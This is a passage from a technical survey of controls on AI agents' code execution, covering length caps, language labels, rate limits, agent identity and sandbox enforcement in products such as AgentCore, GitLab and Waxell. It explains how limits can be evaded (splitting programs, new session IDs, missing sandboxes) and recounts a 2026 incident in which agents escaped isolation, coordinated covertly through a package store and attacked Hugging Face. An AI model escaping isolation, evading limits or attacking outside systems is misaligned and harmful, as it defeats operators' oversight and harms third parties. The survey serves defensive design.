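An optional part of Waxell's library adds the label automatically, marking every command it intercepts as "shell". This is harder to get wrong but less precise, because a command that starts a Python script is also labeled "shell". An operator who allows "shell" therefore allows every language that a shell command can start.

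A harness can make the language label more reliable by using it to choose the interpreter. If the harness sends all code labeled "Python" to the Python interpreter, mislabeled Bash code will usually fail with a syntax error.

Checks on the text can also block too much or too little. Waxell's search for blocked text ignores word boundaries and capitalization, so blocking "ls", the command that lists the files in a folder, would stop the sales agent from running any program that contains the word "totals". Waxell's default entry "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders without asking, doesn't match a command that deletes a single file. No search of the text can find a file path that the program works out only while running.

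*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) runs its agents in an operating-system sandbox that blocks compilers and interpreters for disallowed languages. With a sandbox like this, the sales policy's language rule would hold for everything the program starts, whatever language the request was labelled with.

Such a sandbox still wouldn't limit what Python itself can do. A program in any general-purpose language can interpret another language, so blocking separate interpreters restricts the agent's tools more than it restricts what its code can compute.

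### Experiments that compare languages

The most direct comparison of languages, *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is two years old. The researchers wrote risky Python programs for 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file or visiting a malicious website. They used GPT-4 to translate the programs into Bash, keeping the same files and harmful effect, and corrected faulty translations by hand. They dropped five scenarios from the Bash set because of compatibility problems, such as libraries that Bash lacks, which left 750 programs in Python and 600 in Bash. They then asked agents to run the programs inside a container and used scripts to check whether the harm had occurred.

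Agents usually refused the Bash version less often than the Python version. Guo and colleagues suggest that models may be more cautious with Python because they know it better, or because Python tasks look riskier to them. Both versions were designed to have the same harmful effect, so the difference was in the agents' caution, not in the danger of the code. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are long out of date.

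The translation shows that banning Bash would have left all 25 scenarios possible in Python, and banning Python would have left 20 possible in Bash. *EVOMAL* (2026), a newer test of attacks on coding agents, found almost the same success rate in Python (39.9%) as in Bash and JavaScript (39.2% each).

Models seem to make security mistakes more often in some languages than in others. *The Language of Security* (2026) examined code written by open models in several languages, including Python, C and Java. Python had the highest rate, with at least one vulnerability in about 41% of the snippets that the analysis tool could process. The paper attributes the differences partly to Python's flexible features and many input and output functions, and partly to the snippets' complexity and how each language builds its programs. The tool processed every Python snippet but failed on about 87% of the Java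 ones, so the Java figure is based on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody else might exploit later, and a code-execution policy mainly addresses a different kind of danger. Vulnerabilities matter in software that stays in use, but much less in a program that draws one chart and ends.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a benchmark for agents that run code, compared attacks written in different forms. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when they described the code in words, 55.6% when they gave ordinary instructions, and 48.4% when they contained the code itself. Guo and colleagues had also found that agents refuse risky requests less often when the requests are written in plain language than when they are written in code. A model's caution therefore depends on the form of the request. This matters less for the policy layer, which checks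 the code the agent has written.

### What a length cap can buy

The benefits of a length cap are mostly indirect, and the clearest is that it limits the work of checking code. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on a software package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. The attackers hid their code in a 4.5-megabyte file, more than 500 times the length that the sales policy allows. Many language models can't read a file that long at once, so detectors that rely on them often skip it. Some providers also charge a higher rate for very long inputs. A length cap would fail closed, refusing the file instead of skipping the check.

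Short code also seems easier to review well. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested models on files with a known flaw, varying the file's size and the flaw's position independently. The models became less likely to find the flaw as the file grew or as the flaw moved towards the end. *MalTotal* (2026), which tested models on malicious code in five languages, likewise found that irrelevant context could make them less accurate and more expensive to use. A person approving 11,400 characters of code probably reads less carefully than one approving 1,200.

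A length cap might also reduce accidents. A long program can carry out dozens of steps before the model receives any output, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps. With shorter programs, the model can catch a mistake before it writes the next one. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

Recent agent designs favour longer programs. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write one program for a whole workflow instead of calling tools one at a time. To summarise a data file of several gigabytes, such an agent writes a script that loads the file, selects the rows it needs, calculates the statistics and formats the answer. The data stays in the sandbox and only the result returns to the model, which considerably reduces the running time and the amount of text the model has to process.

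A length cap would block the longest of these programs or force the agent to split them, which would lose some of the savings. But Felendler and colleagues also find that the design gives attackers more opportunities, and they recommend checking the code before it runs as well as using a container. Shorter programs would be easier to check.

### The precedent in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has used length limits as a safety measure for years. BPF, the facility that ClawLess uses to check system calls, lets users load small programs into the kernel. Its modern form is usually known as eBPF. A faulty program there could crash the computer or leak anything in its memory, so a component called the verifier tries to prove that each program is safe before it runs. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes the process:

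1. The verifier maps the program's branches and rejects the program if it contains code that can never run.
2. It goes through the instructions one by one and records the type and range of every value the program could be holding.
3. At each branch, it splits the analysis. If a number is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30.
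4. It rejects the program if any path could break a rule, for example by reading forbidden memory or never ending.

A program that passes the verifier can run at full speed, without slow checks along the way. But the number of paths the verifier may have to examine can double at every branch. Ten independent branches can produce 1,024 paths, and 20 can produce more than a million. The verifier therefore needs a limit on the total number of instructions it examines across all paths, as well as the limit on the program's length.

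| Limit | Before Linux 5.2 | Since 5.2, privileged users | Since 5.2, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the program | 4,096 | 1 million | 4,096 |
| Instructions examined across all paths | 128k | 1 million | 1 million |

The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives the current BPF limits as 4,096 and 1 million instructions. According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), privileged users are those with broad administrator rights or, since Linux 5.8, a BPF-specific permission.

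When the kernel's developers raised the limits, they put less weight on a program's length and more on the work of checking it. Starovoitov wrote in *bpf*, his note on the change, that users had already found ways around the 4,096-instruction limit. For privileged users, he explained, acceptance would now depend on how capable the verifier was rather than on the program's size.

A short program can take more work to check than a long one with no loops or branches, because the verifier examines a loop once for every pass. A 20-instruction loop that repeats 100 times uses at least 2,000 instructions of the allowance, and more if it contains branches.

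The comparison with Python is weak for two reasons. An eBPF program can call only the functions that the kernel lists for its type, so its language is in effect restricted, while a Python program can load large libraries that were never part of the request. The sales policy also has no verifier to examine every path through the program, so its cap loses most of the benefit that justified the kernel's limits.

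Even a verifier rejects some safe programs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the only way for a developer to find out whether a program will pass is to try loading it. Cilium, a networking project that relies heavily on eBPF, regularly has to adjust its code to satisfy the verifier.

### Short programs and divided work

A length cap limits only the code that the agent writes. One line can call a library with thousands of lines, start a program already on the machine, or repeat an operation on every file in a folder. For the RedCode tests, Guo and colleagues kept their programs concise and discarded very long ones. Before testing any agent, they ran each program to confirm that it caused the intended harm. Hundreds of these short programs did, including some that deleted important system files.

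A cap on each request also doesn't limit work that an agent spreads over several requests. An agent could split Request C, the 11,400-character program that merges twelve tables, into one request that saves half-finished tables in the workspace and another that completes them. An honest agent could sensibly do this, but the policy layer would check each half separately, and a reviewer might miss a problem that appears only when the two are read together.

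The same gap exists in the kernel. An eBPF program can pass control to another through a "tail call", and the verifier checks each program separately. eBPF Docs calls this a popular way to work around the complexity limit. The kernel does cap the number of tail calls, at 32 in the source code that Starovoitov changed. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a cap on the total code admitted per minute, which depends on a reliable rate limit.

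### Whether dangerous programs are longer

In one large collection of code, malicious scripts were much longer on average than harmless ones. *Can LLMs Handle WebShell Detection?* (2025) assembled 26,594 scripts in PHP, a language for websites. Of these, 4,929 were web shells, which give an attacker remote control of a web server. The web shells averaged 30,857 tokens (the units of text that language models process), compared with 2,243 for the harmless scripts.

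These averages could easily mislead an operator who is setting a length cap. A few enormous files can raise an average, and the longest web shell had almost 1.4 million tokens. The researchers also added synthetic examples with disguised code, and disguising a program can make it longer. If a token is three or four characters, the average harmless script had roughly 7,000 to 9,000 characters, so an 8,000-character cap would probably block many harmless scripts too. An attacker who knew about the cap could also write a shorter program.

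*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested how easily small changes to code mislead models that look for vulnerabilities. Longer functions were slightly harder to disguise. The correlations were only −0.12 and −0.17 for the two OpenAI models it reports, so length explains at most about 3% of the variation.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length on the danger of an agent's request. The 2025 study of flaws in files comes closest because it varied file size independently, but it measured how well models find vulnerabilities. A proper test would send programs with the same harmful effect but different lengths through an agent and its policy layer. RedCode did something similar for languages, but its programs were too alike in length to answer this question. A limit of 8,000 characters, or any other number, therefore has no experimental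 support as a measure of danger.

### What no check of the text can settle

Better analysis of a program's text would help, but it can't remove all the uncertainty. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a related theorem to cover actions a program takes along the way, which are closer to what an operator cares about.

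For any computation, it is possible to write a program that carries it out and then deletes the sales records. The program deletes the records only if the computation finishes, so a perfect test for deletion would also be a perfect test for whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists.

Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can determine about a program's behavior. It doesn't apply to a program's language and length, which are features of its text. A policy layer can therefore always count the characters correctly, but the count doesn't measure what the program does.

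Even with a length cap, it can be impossible in practice to tell whether a program will do harm. A few lines of Python, far shorter than 8,000 characters, could check each even number above 2 in turn and delete the sales records if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever delete the records.

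A time limit helps more, because an operator could run the program on a copy of the data until the limit and see whether it deletes anything. Waxell's default limit is 30 seconds. The result is reliable if the real run starts from the same data and receives the same replies from other systems. The review system Caper uses a trial run for a similar purpose.

A checker can also avoid wrong approvals by accepting only programs that it can prove safe, as the eBPF verifier does. Such a checker will always reject some safe programs, though adding rules can reduce their number. So an operator who wants a guarantee from checking the text of general-purpose code has to accept some false blocks.

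### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watches a program run doesn't have to predict its behaviour. It waits until the program is about to take a forbidden step and then stops it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies are beyond the reach of any monitor that works this way. Let P be the policy, Π the set of runs that a program could produce, and p the test that the monitor applies to a single run. The policy must meet three conditions:

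- **It judges each run separately.** P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π.
- **Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.** If p(τ) is false for the beginning of a run, τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- **Every violation appears after a finite number of steps.** If p(σ) is false, there is some number i for which the first i steps of σ already fail the test.

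Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because each violation ends in a specific forbidden operation. Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a "file read" state and allows anything except sending. Strands Box can apply the same kind of rule when it blocks a web connection because the agent has read customer data.

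Some reasonable policies fail the conditions. Suppose an operator wants the sales chart to reveal nothing about any individual customer. Whether a chart meets this policy depends partly on how it would have looked if a customer's records had been different, so the monitor would need information about runs that never happened. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on reading customer records, but that would also block harmless charts. A monitor of this kind also can't guarantee that the agent will eventually produce a chart, because at any step of a run without one, the agent could still produce it later.

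The rules themselves can become too complicated to analyse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers a rule language with two unbounded counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. No general method can tell whether a policy in that language could ever deny anything. The paper also describes a narrower rule language for which software can always determine this. Cedar avoids the difficulty by keeping no counters.

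Schneider warns that a rule against sending works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Restricting languages can help if the restriction covers the interpreters in the sandbox as well as the language label on the code. If the sales agent's sandbox contains Python but no shell, compiler or second interpreter, the operator has to find and block fewer ways of sending data.

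## Whether a rate limit can be tied to one agent

Because the sales agent can send one program after another, the total amount of code it can run depends on the rate limit as well as the length cap. That total is easy to work out for one agent but harder to control when an agent can start other agents or many agents work together, because the policy layer has to identify which allowance each request uses.

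A rate limit won't stop a program that does its harm in one execution, such as the sixty-character program that overwrites the sales records. Rate limits help with failures that depend on repetition. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that keeps retrying a failing tool through the night, which can be very expensive even though each retry is legitimate.

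### How much a token bucket admits

The sales policy uses a token bucket. Let b be the number of tokens the bucket can hold and r the number it regains each minute. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and over the next t minutes it gains at most rt more. Each execution spends one token, so the number of executions, E, has an upper limit:

E ≤ b + rt

With b = 5 and r = 10, the agent can run at most 15 programs in a minute and 605 in an hour. It reaches these totals if it starts with a full bucket and uses each new token as soon as the token arrives. At 8,000 characters a program, that is 120,000 characters of code in a minute and 4.84 million in an hour.

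The size of the bucket matters mainly over short periods. The initial five tokens account for a third of the executions in the first minute but less than 1% of those in an hour. An operator can set b to suit the agent's work, such as sending five short queries at once, and use r to control the total. QQL, a small server program, gives each signed-in user a separate bucket. When it refuses a request, it returns the number of seconds until the next token. A harness could wait that long before retrying.

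A simpler design counts requests in fixed time windows and resets the count at the start of each one. An agent can use its full limit just before a reset and again just after it, sending twice the limit in a short time. With a limit of 10 a minute, it could start ten programs at 12:00:59 and ten more at 12:01:00.

A sliding window avoids this by counting the programs started in the minute before each new request. It allows at most ten programs to start in any minute, though all ten can start at once.

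| Design | Most in one second | Most in one minute | Most in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket: 5 tokens, 10 a minute | 5 | 15 | 605 |
| Fixed window: 10 a minute | 20 | 20 | 610 |
| Sliding window: 10 a minute | 10 | 10 | 600 |

A sliding window and a token bucket allow nearly the same hourly totals, so the choice between them mostly affects bursts. A sliding window must also store the time of every recent request, while a token bucket needs only the current number of tokens and the time of the last update.

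### What existing products limit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can attach quotas to an agent's identifier. Agent-OS's *Policy Schema Reference*, which documents the toolkit's rule engine, lists defaults of 60 requests a minute, 1,000 requests an hour, five executions at once and 30 seconds per execution. Other defaults in the toolkit allow ten executions at once, so an operator should set that limit explicitly.

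An agent that sends 60 requests a minute uses up its hourly quota in less than 17 minutes. If every program runs for the full 30 seconds, the limit of five simultaneous executions allows only ten a minute. The limit of 60 a minute makes a difference only when programs take less than five seconds on average.

AWS's AgentCore gateway can limit requests, open connections and the amount of text that models process. According to *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, a request counts as one whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds. AWS argues that customers need all three limits because agents run up costs in different ways. A retry loop produces many requests, a reasoning-heavy task makes the model process a lot of text, and a long research session can hold a connection open with little traffic.

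The number of programs an agent runs is also a poor guide to how much computing those programs use, because one may draw a chart in a second while another runs until it reaches its time limit. A policy on code execution therefore needs a limit on running time as well as a rate limit.

AgentCore's rate limits fail open, meaning that a request goes ahead if the rate-limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't determine whose allowance applies. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. Failing open keeps a service available during a fault, but it removes the limit on a runaway agent. The invented policy fails closed, so it blocks the request in these cases.

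AgentCore also applies rate limits before access policies, so a request that a policy later denies still counts against the allowance. Under the invented policy, denied requests don't count. Counting them slows down an agent that keeps testing the rules, but an agent that breaks them by mistake can use up its allowance without running anything. AWS suggests a rate limit of zero for callers that the access policy would always refuse, so that they don't use up an allowance they share with others.

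GitHub's agentic workflows, which start AI agents in response to events in a code repository, limit how many runs each user can start. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* sets the limit at five runs in 60 minutes. By default, the limit exempts anyone with write access to the repository, so it mainly affects outsiders. GitHub also allows only one agent job at a time for each AI engine and stops the agent after 20 minutes unless the operator changes the setting. The limit on runs doesn't restrict how many programs an agent executes during a run.

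### Counting programs that haven't finished

Dogwood, the policy language that Strands Box uses, can count earlier requests and add up values from them. For each action, AgentCore records a "request" event when it authorises the call, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when the policy denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can use up to 24 hours of these events, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

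An operator could use Dogwood to cap the total amount of code an agent runs. This rule adapts an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, with an invented tool and argument:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RunCode",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
    (sum len for (len: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 1m
        (AgentCore::Action::"RunCode"::request{
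          eventResource: resource,
          input.codeLength: len
        } && tp(t)))) == total
    && total > 40000
};
```

The rule adds up the lengths of the programs requested in the past minute, including the new one, and blocks the new one if the total exceeds 40,000 characters. The sales agent could still split the 11,400-character request C in two, but it could no longer run 120,000 characters of code in a minute. As with the Cedar rule, the harness would have to measure each program's length.

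This rule counts requests rather than responses, which matters when an agent makes several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an AWS example in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent starts three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the policy adds up responses, no transfer has completed at any of the three checks, so it allows all $6,000. If it adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and it blocks the last transfer.

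The same mistake is easy to make with code execution, because programs take time to run. Suppose a rule admits a new program whenever fewer than N have finished in the past minute, and a separate limit allows c programs to run at once. The rule can then admit N + c − 1 programs in a minute, because N − 1 could have finished while c others are running. For N = 10 and c = 5, that is 14 programs instead of 10. Without a limit on simultaneous programs, any number could start before the first one finished.

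Counting requests enforces a rate limit only if the system checks the total and records the new request in a single step. Otherwise, two gateway servers could read the same total and each admit another program when the limit allows only one more.

Some rules do need to depend on a result. For example, an approval should count only after somebody has given it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that rate limits usually concern attempts, while prerequisite rules usually concern outcomes.

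One of AWS's example rules is meant to make each approval good for one transfer, so it permits a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the approval. As written, two transfers that start together could both use the same approval, because neither has finished when the policy engine checks the other. A rule that lets a person approve one run of a program would have the same flaw if it followed this pattern.

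An operator may also want to limit something that nobody can measure until the work is done. When AgentCore limits the text that models process, it estimates the length of the input, deducts that amount before the call, and corrects the total afterwards. A policy on code execution could treat running time similarly, reserving the full 30 seconds when a program starts and giving back any unused time.

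AWS is inconsistent about whether denied attempts count towards a rate limit. Its documentation describes "request" events as records of authorised calls, but its guidance on writing policies includes denied calls among the attempts that a rate limit counts. If denials count, an agent that keeps retrying can prolong its own block. Otherwise, it can continue as soon as enough of its earlier requests are outside the window.

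Rules about past events also have drawbacks that Cedar's simpler rules avoid. InfoQ reports that they can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on them. An operator who adds the rule above would have to find any conflicts with other rules by testing or careful reading.

### Whose allowance a request uses

These limits work only if the policy layer attributes each request correctly. In AgentCore, a Dogwood rule covers only the events of one session. The caller chooses the session's ID and sends it with every request, so it can reset the count by choosing a new ID. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. AWS also says AgentCore can't enforce a cap on one customer's transfers across several simultaneous sessions.

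Session IDs are less of a problem if the harness chooses them, the model can't change them, and the agent's programs can't send their own requests to the gateway. The "closed workspace" profile blocks those requests by switching off the network. Updating the rules can still reset the count, because AWS ends open sessions when an operator adds or changes a Dogwood rule that depends on past events, and new sessions start with an empty history.

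AgentCore's ordinary rate limits can instead use a field that the operator chooses from a signed identity token. The gateway can keep a separate count for each value of that field, so a permanent user identifier gives each user one allowance. But some fields have a different value in every token, so a caller would get a new allowance with each new token. AWS advises against using these fields.

The operator must also decide whether an agent's requests count against the agent's limit or the user's. Suppose ten employees use the same sales agent. If the agent makes each request under the identity of the employee who asked for the work, that employee's limit applies. An employee who uses three agents this way has one allowance for all three. If the agent signs in under its own identity, the limits on individual employees no longer apply to its requests. In this case, AWS tells operators to add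 a limit for the agent. All ten employees then share one allowance, and one of them could use all of it.

Identity information can also get lost between systems. AgentCore forwards it automatically between its own gateways and the environments that run agents. If a request passes through the company's own server, the company has to write code to forward the information. Even then, AWS doesn't carry a session's history across AWS accounts or regions.

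| System | What the limit is attached to | What gives a caller a new allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | an agent's identifier | a new identifier |
| AgentCore rate limits | a chosen field, such as user, role or tool | a new value in that field |
| Dogwood rules in AgentCore | a session | a new session ID |
| GitHub agentic workflows | a user | another user's account |

In each system, a component outside the agent's control has to issue the identity, and the operator has to avoid accidentally giving several agents the same one. Agent-OS's sample code for converting an older policy file stores every rate limit under the name "default", so an operator who wants separate limits for each agent has to add them.

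### Agents that start other agents

A reliable identity for each agent doesn't limit what a group can do. If n agents each have a bucket like the sales agent's, together they can start up to

n(b + rt)

programs in t minutes. A group of 1,200 could start 18,000 programs in a minute, with 6,000 of them starting at once, and no agent would exceed its own limit.

An agent may have a good reason to start others, for example to analyse sales in several regions at the same time, but the number can grow quickly. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. If this continued, the fifth generation alone would contain 243 agents. GitHub prevents this by letting a workflow assign work to only one agent by default. If an operator raises the limit, GitHub still waits ten seconds between assignments.

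Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, describe a Python version of Codex they developed at JPMorgan Chase. It limits each parent to ten child agents, depth to five, and each session to 100 agents. The session limit is by far the tightest, since the other two alone would allow 111,110 descendants if depth counts the levels below the first agent.

Each child agent in this system has its own sandbox scope and approval context. If each also had its own rate limit, the same as the sales agent's, the 100 agents could start 1,500 programs in a minute. A new session would allow another 100 agents, so the effectiveness of a per-session limit also depends on who can start sessions.

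An operator can avoid multiplying the allowance by making all of an owner's agents share a bucket. If that bucket holds B tokens and regains R a minute, the agents can start at most B + Rt programs, however many agents there are. The disadvantage is that one busy agent can block the rest. AWS recommends combining a shared limit with individual ones. In its example, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and no user can make more than 20. With both kinds of bucket, the limit for n agents is

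E ≤ min(n(b + rt), B + Rt)

Suppose an owner's ten sales agents share a bucket that holds 20 tokens and regains 40 a minute. Their individual limits would together allow 150 programs in a minute, but the shared bucket allows only 60. Under a steady load, the bucket allows 40 programs a minute, or about four per agent if all ten are equally busy.

Alternatively, each parent could give its children part of its own allowance, so the total stays the same however many agents it starts. But the parent has to estimate how much each child will need, and a child that runs out may stop halfway through a task while another has unused tokens.

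### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

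The investigation's findings are evidence of how a large group of agents can work together. The investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it doesn't show how well a rate limit would have restrained the agents.

A cap on child agents would not have kept this group small, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and they organised themselves afterwards. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, which then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Some agents also recruited others that were low on budget to run experiments that were likely to make the recruits fail their own tasks. Limiting each agent's budget did little to limit the group's projects, since work could move to an agent with more budget left.

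The attack was slow compared with the rates that the products above allow. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions from between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of 2.7 a minute for all the agents together. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026). The sales policy would let a single agent run ten programs a minute.

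The comparison is rough because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the logs of one sandbox the agents used, and the total leaves out much of what they did elsewhere. One action also may not correspond to one execution request, and a daily average doesn't show bursts. Still, a limit generous enough for ordinary work would probably have allowed activity at this pace. A much stricter limit might have delayed the attack, because the agents relied on trying many approaches. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

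The agents' messages were also infrequent. Wijk and colleagues counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of the main message board, an average of roughly one per agent every eight minutes. Sharing files took more traffic because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. A limit on how often each agent could write to the package store might therefore have hindered file sharing much more than conversation.

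Hugging Face would have struggled to apply a limit to each agent. The agents used access keys they had found on the internet and sent some of their requests through a sandbox belonging to another company's customer. A limit based on accounts would have counted requests made with those keys against the accounts' real owners. OpenAI could have counted by agent more easily because it had launched all of them and could have assigned each one an identity beforehand.

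The agents' combined traffic was easier to notice than the activity of any one agent. On 4 July, before the runs that led to the attack, agents sent so many requests to the package store that it failed. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, then replaced the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating through the new store. An alert on total traffic might have warned OpenAI earlier, but OpenAI would still have needed to close the channel the agents were using.

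Ending the agents' runs seems to have had a larger effect. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at about the same time, probably because of an outside process, and activity on the message board fell sharply. The agents that stopped included all 11 that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. This suggests that an operator should limit how long agents can run as well as how often they can act, although agents can pass their notes to successors.

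OpenAI would have needed a very high cap on total executions to run tens of thousands of agents at once. It could have set a much lower cap on connections to outside services, since the agents' tasks didn't require them to attack Hugging Face. If an agent needs no outside services, a sandbox can block all such connections, as long as the code runs inside it.

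## Whether the required sandbox is in place when code runs

A sandbox can block an agent's outside connections only if the agent's code runs inside it. In the invented sales policy, the policy layer checks that a request names the "closed workspace" profile, and the operating system must then enforce that profile. In between, the sandbox may fail to start, or it may start with settings the operator didn't intend.

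A rule can specify a sandbox, trigger a warning when it is missing, block code from running without it, or require proof that its settings are active. The table applies each kind of rule to request A, the sales chart. The harness in this example runs code directly on the host when it has no sandbox, unless a rule forbids doing so.

| What the rule does | The sandbox fails to start | The sandbox starts, but its network is open |
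|---|---|---|
| Asks for a sandbox | the code runs | the code runs |
| Warns if it is missing | the code runs, with a warning | the code runs, with no warning |
| Refuses to run without it | the code doesn't run | the code runs |
| Demands proof of the settings | the code doesn't run | the code doesn't run |

The invented policy blocks code from running if the sandbox fails to start. It would still allow code to run in a sandbox with an open network, because it doesn't check the profile's settings.

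### GitLab's default

GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, runs agents on machines called runners and calls each agent's job a flow. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, flows normally run inside Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a tool that checks every network request against a list of permitted domains and limits which folders the flow can write to. The container image must include this tool, and the job must have permission to create namespaces, the Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files and users.

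If either is missing, GitLab runs the flow anyway to keep flows working, and puts a warning in the job's log. The flow can then connect to anything its runner can reach, because the sandbox enforces all of the administrator's network rules. An administrator can list up to 500 permitted domains and 500 blocked ones for a whole group of projects, and can prevent individual projects from permitting more.

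A sandbox can fail to start if a project builds its own image and leaves out one of the three programs that Sandbox Runtime depends on. It can also fail with the hardened image that GitLab offers customers with strict compliance requirements. This image runs without administrator rights, so its sandbox works only if the runner's host lets ordinary users create namespaces. On a host that doesn't, the customer's flows could run without a sandbox.

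"A flow can run fine and still be unprotected," GitLab says in a guide to testing the sandbox. People may miss the warning in the log because they have little reason to read it when a job succeeds.

### Making the job fail instead

GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job fails with an error if the sandbox can't start. It applies to every project in the group, and no project can turn it off in its own configuration file. The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8, and network controls for whole groups arrived in 18.11. Until 19.6, administrators could write network rules for all their projects but couldn't require the sandbox that enforced them.

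Failing closed means that a badly built image or a misconfigured runner stops legitimate work. An operator could reduce the disruption by leaving the setting off at first, fixing the images and runners that produce warnings in the logs, and then turning it on. Waxell recommends much the same progression from warnings to blocking for its own rules. The flows would be unprotected until the setting is on, so this approach is safer with a firewall around the runners.

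GitLab already fails closed in another part of the same product. According to its *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if a persistent error prevents GitLab from working out the rules for which tools that agent may use. A missing sandbox seems at least as serious, since it can open the whole network to code that nobody has read.

### A check that the project controls

GitLab enforces its sandbox requirement by checking for a command called "srt" in the job. A project that uses a custom image or a setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee the project's flows are isolated. Like a language label supplied by the agent, the check relies on information from the party it is supposed to restrict.

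The setup script, which installs software the flow needs, is itself a risk because it runs before the sandbox starts. According to GitLab's *security considerations*, it also runs with the credentials of whoever triggers the flow, who may not have written the script. Someone who can change the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs outside the sandbox under a colleague's identity.

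An agent might also propose such a change, since a flow can write to its working folder. But GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a change has no effect until somebody merges it. GitLab advises projects to require a security reviewer's approval before the merge. NVIDIA's guidance would block the agent from writing to the file at all.

For jobs that might run without a sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting outgoing traffic where they run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. A project's image and setup script normally can't change that firewall. The firewall still works when the sandbox is missing, but it is cruder because it doesn't protect files and may have to allow all the traffic that any job on the runner needs.

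### Waxell's "sandbox_required"

Waxell's "sandbox_required" setting only warns when no sandbox is available, even in a sample policy that otherwise blocks violations, so the choice between "warn" and "block" doesn't seem to apply to a missing sandbox. Waxell's list of checks made before code runs includes languages, commands, file paths, packages, running time and output, but not the sandbox.

This matters more because Waxell's other rules are looser for agents that are supposed to run in a sandbox. For agents that run code directly on the host, Waxell recommends blocking "wget" and "curl", two common programs for transferring data online. Its sample policy for sandboxed agents permits both, on the grounds that the sandbox is isolated. If the sandbox is missing and Waxell only warns, the code runs on the host under rules written for a sandbox. An operator should therefore write the other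 rules as if there were no sandbox, unless another component blocks the code when the sandbox is missing.

The warnings can also become routine. If a company has one policy for sandboxed agents and another for local ones, but forgets to assign each policy to particular agents, Waxell applies both to every agent. The local agents then produce sandbox warnings even though they are running as intended. People who see such warnings every day will probably pay less attention to one caused by a real failure.

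### Settings that administrators impose

An administrator's list of permitted Codex profiles stops users from choosing a weaker one, but a permitted profile still has to work as described on each user's computer. OpenAI enforces the same profile with different software on macOS, Linux and Windows. Programs could ignore the network settings in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, so requiring that sandbox on every Windows computer would not have reliably blocked network access.

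Anthropic's internal rules allow more choice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company covers its staff's most autonomous uses of agents with either a sandbox or the classifiers from auto mode. Anthropic is also building controls into the internal service that runs its models, so that employees can't accidentally run agents with weaker protection. That service is a promising place to enforce a requirement because an agent needs a model to do anything, even if an employee forgets a setting on their laptop.

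### Pre-flight probes

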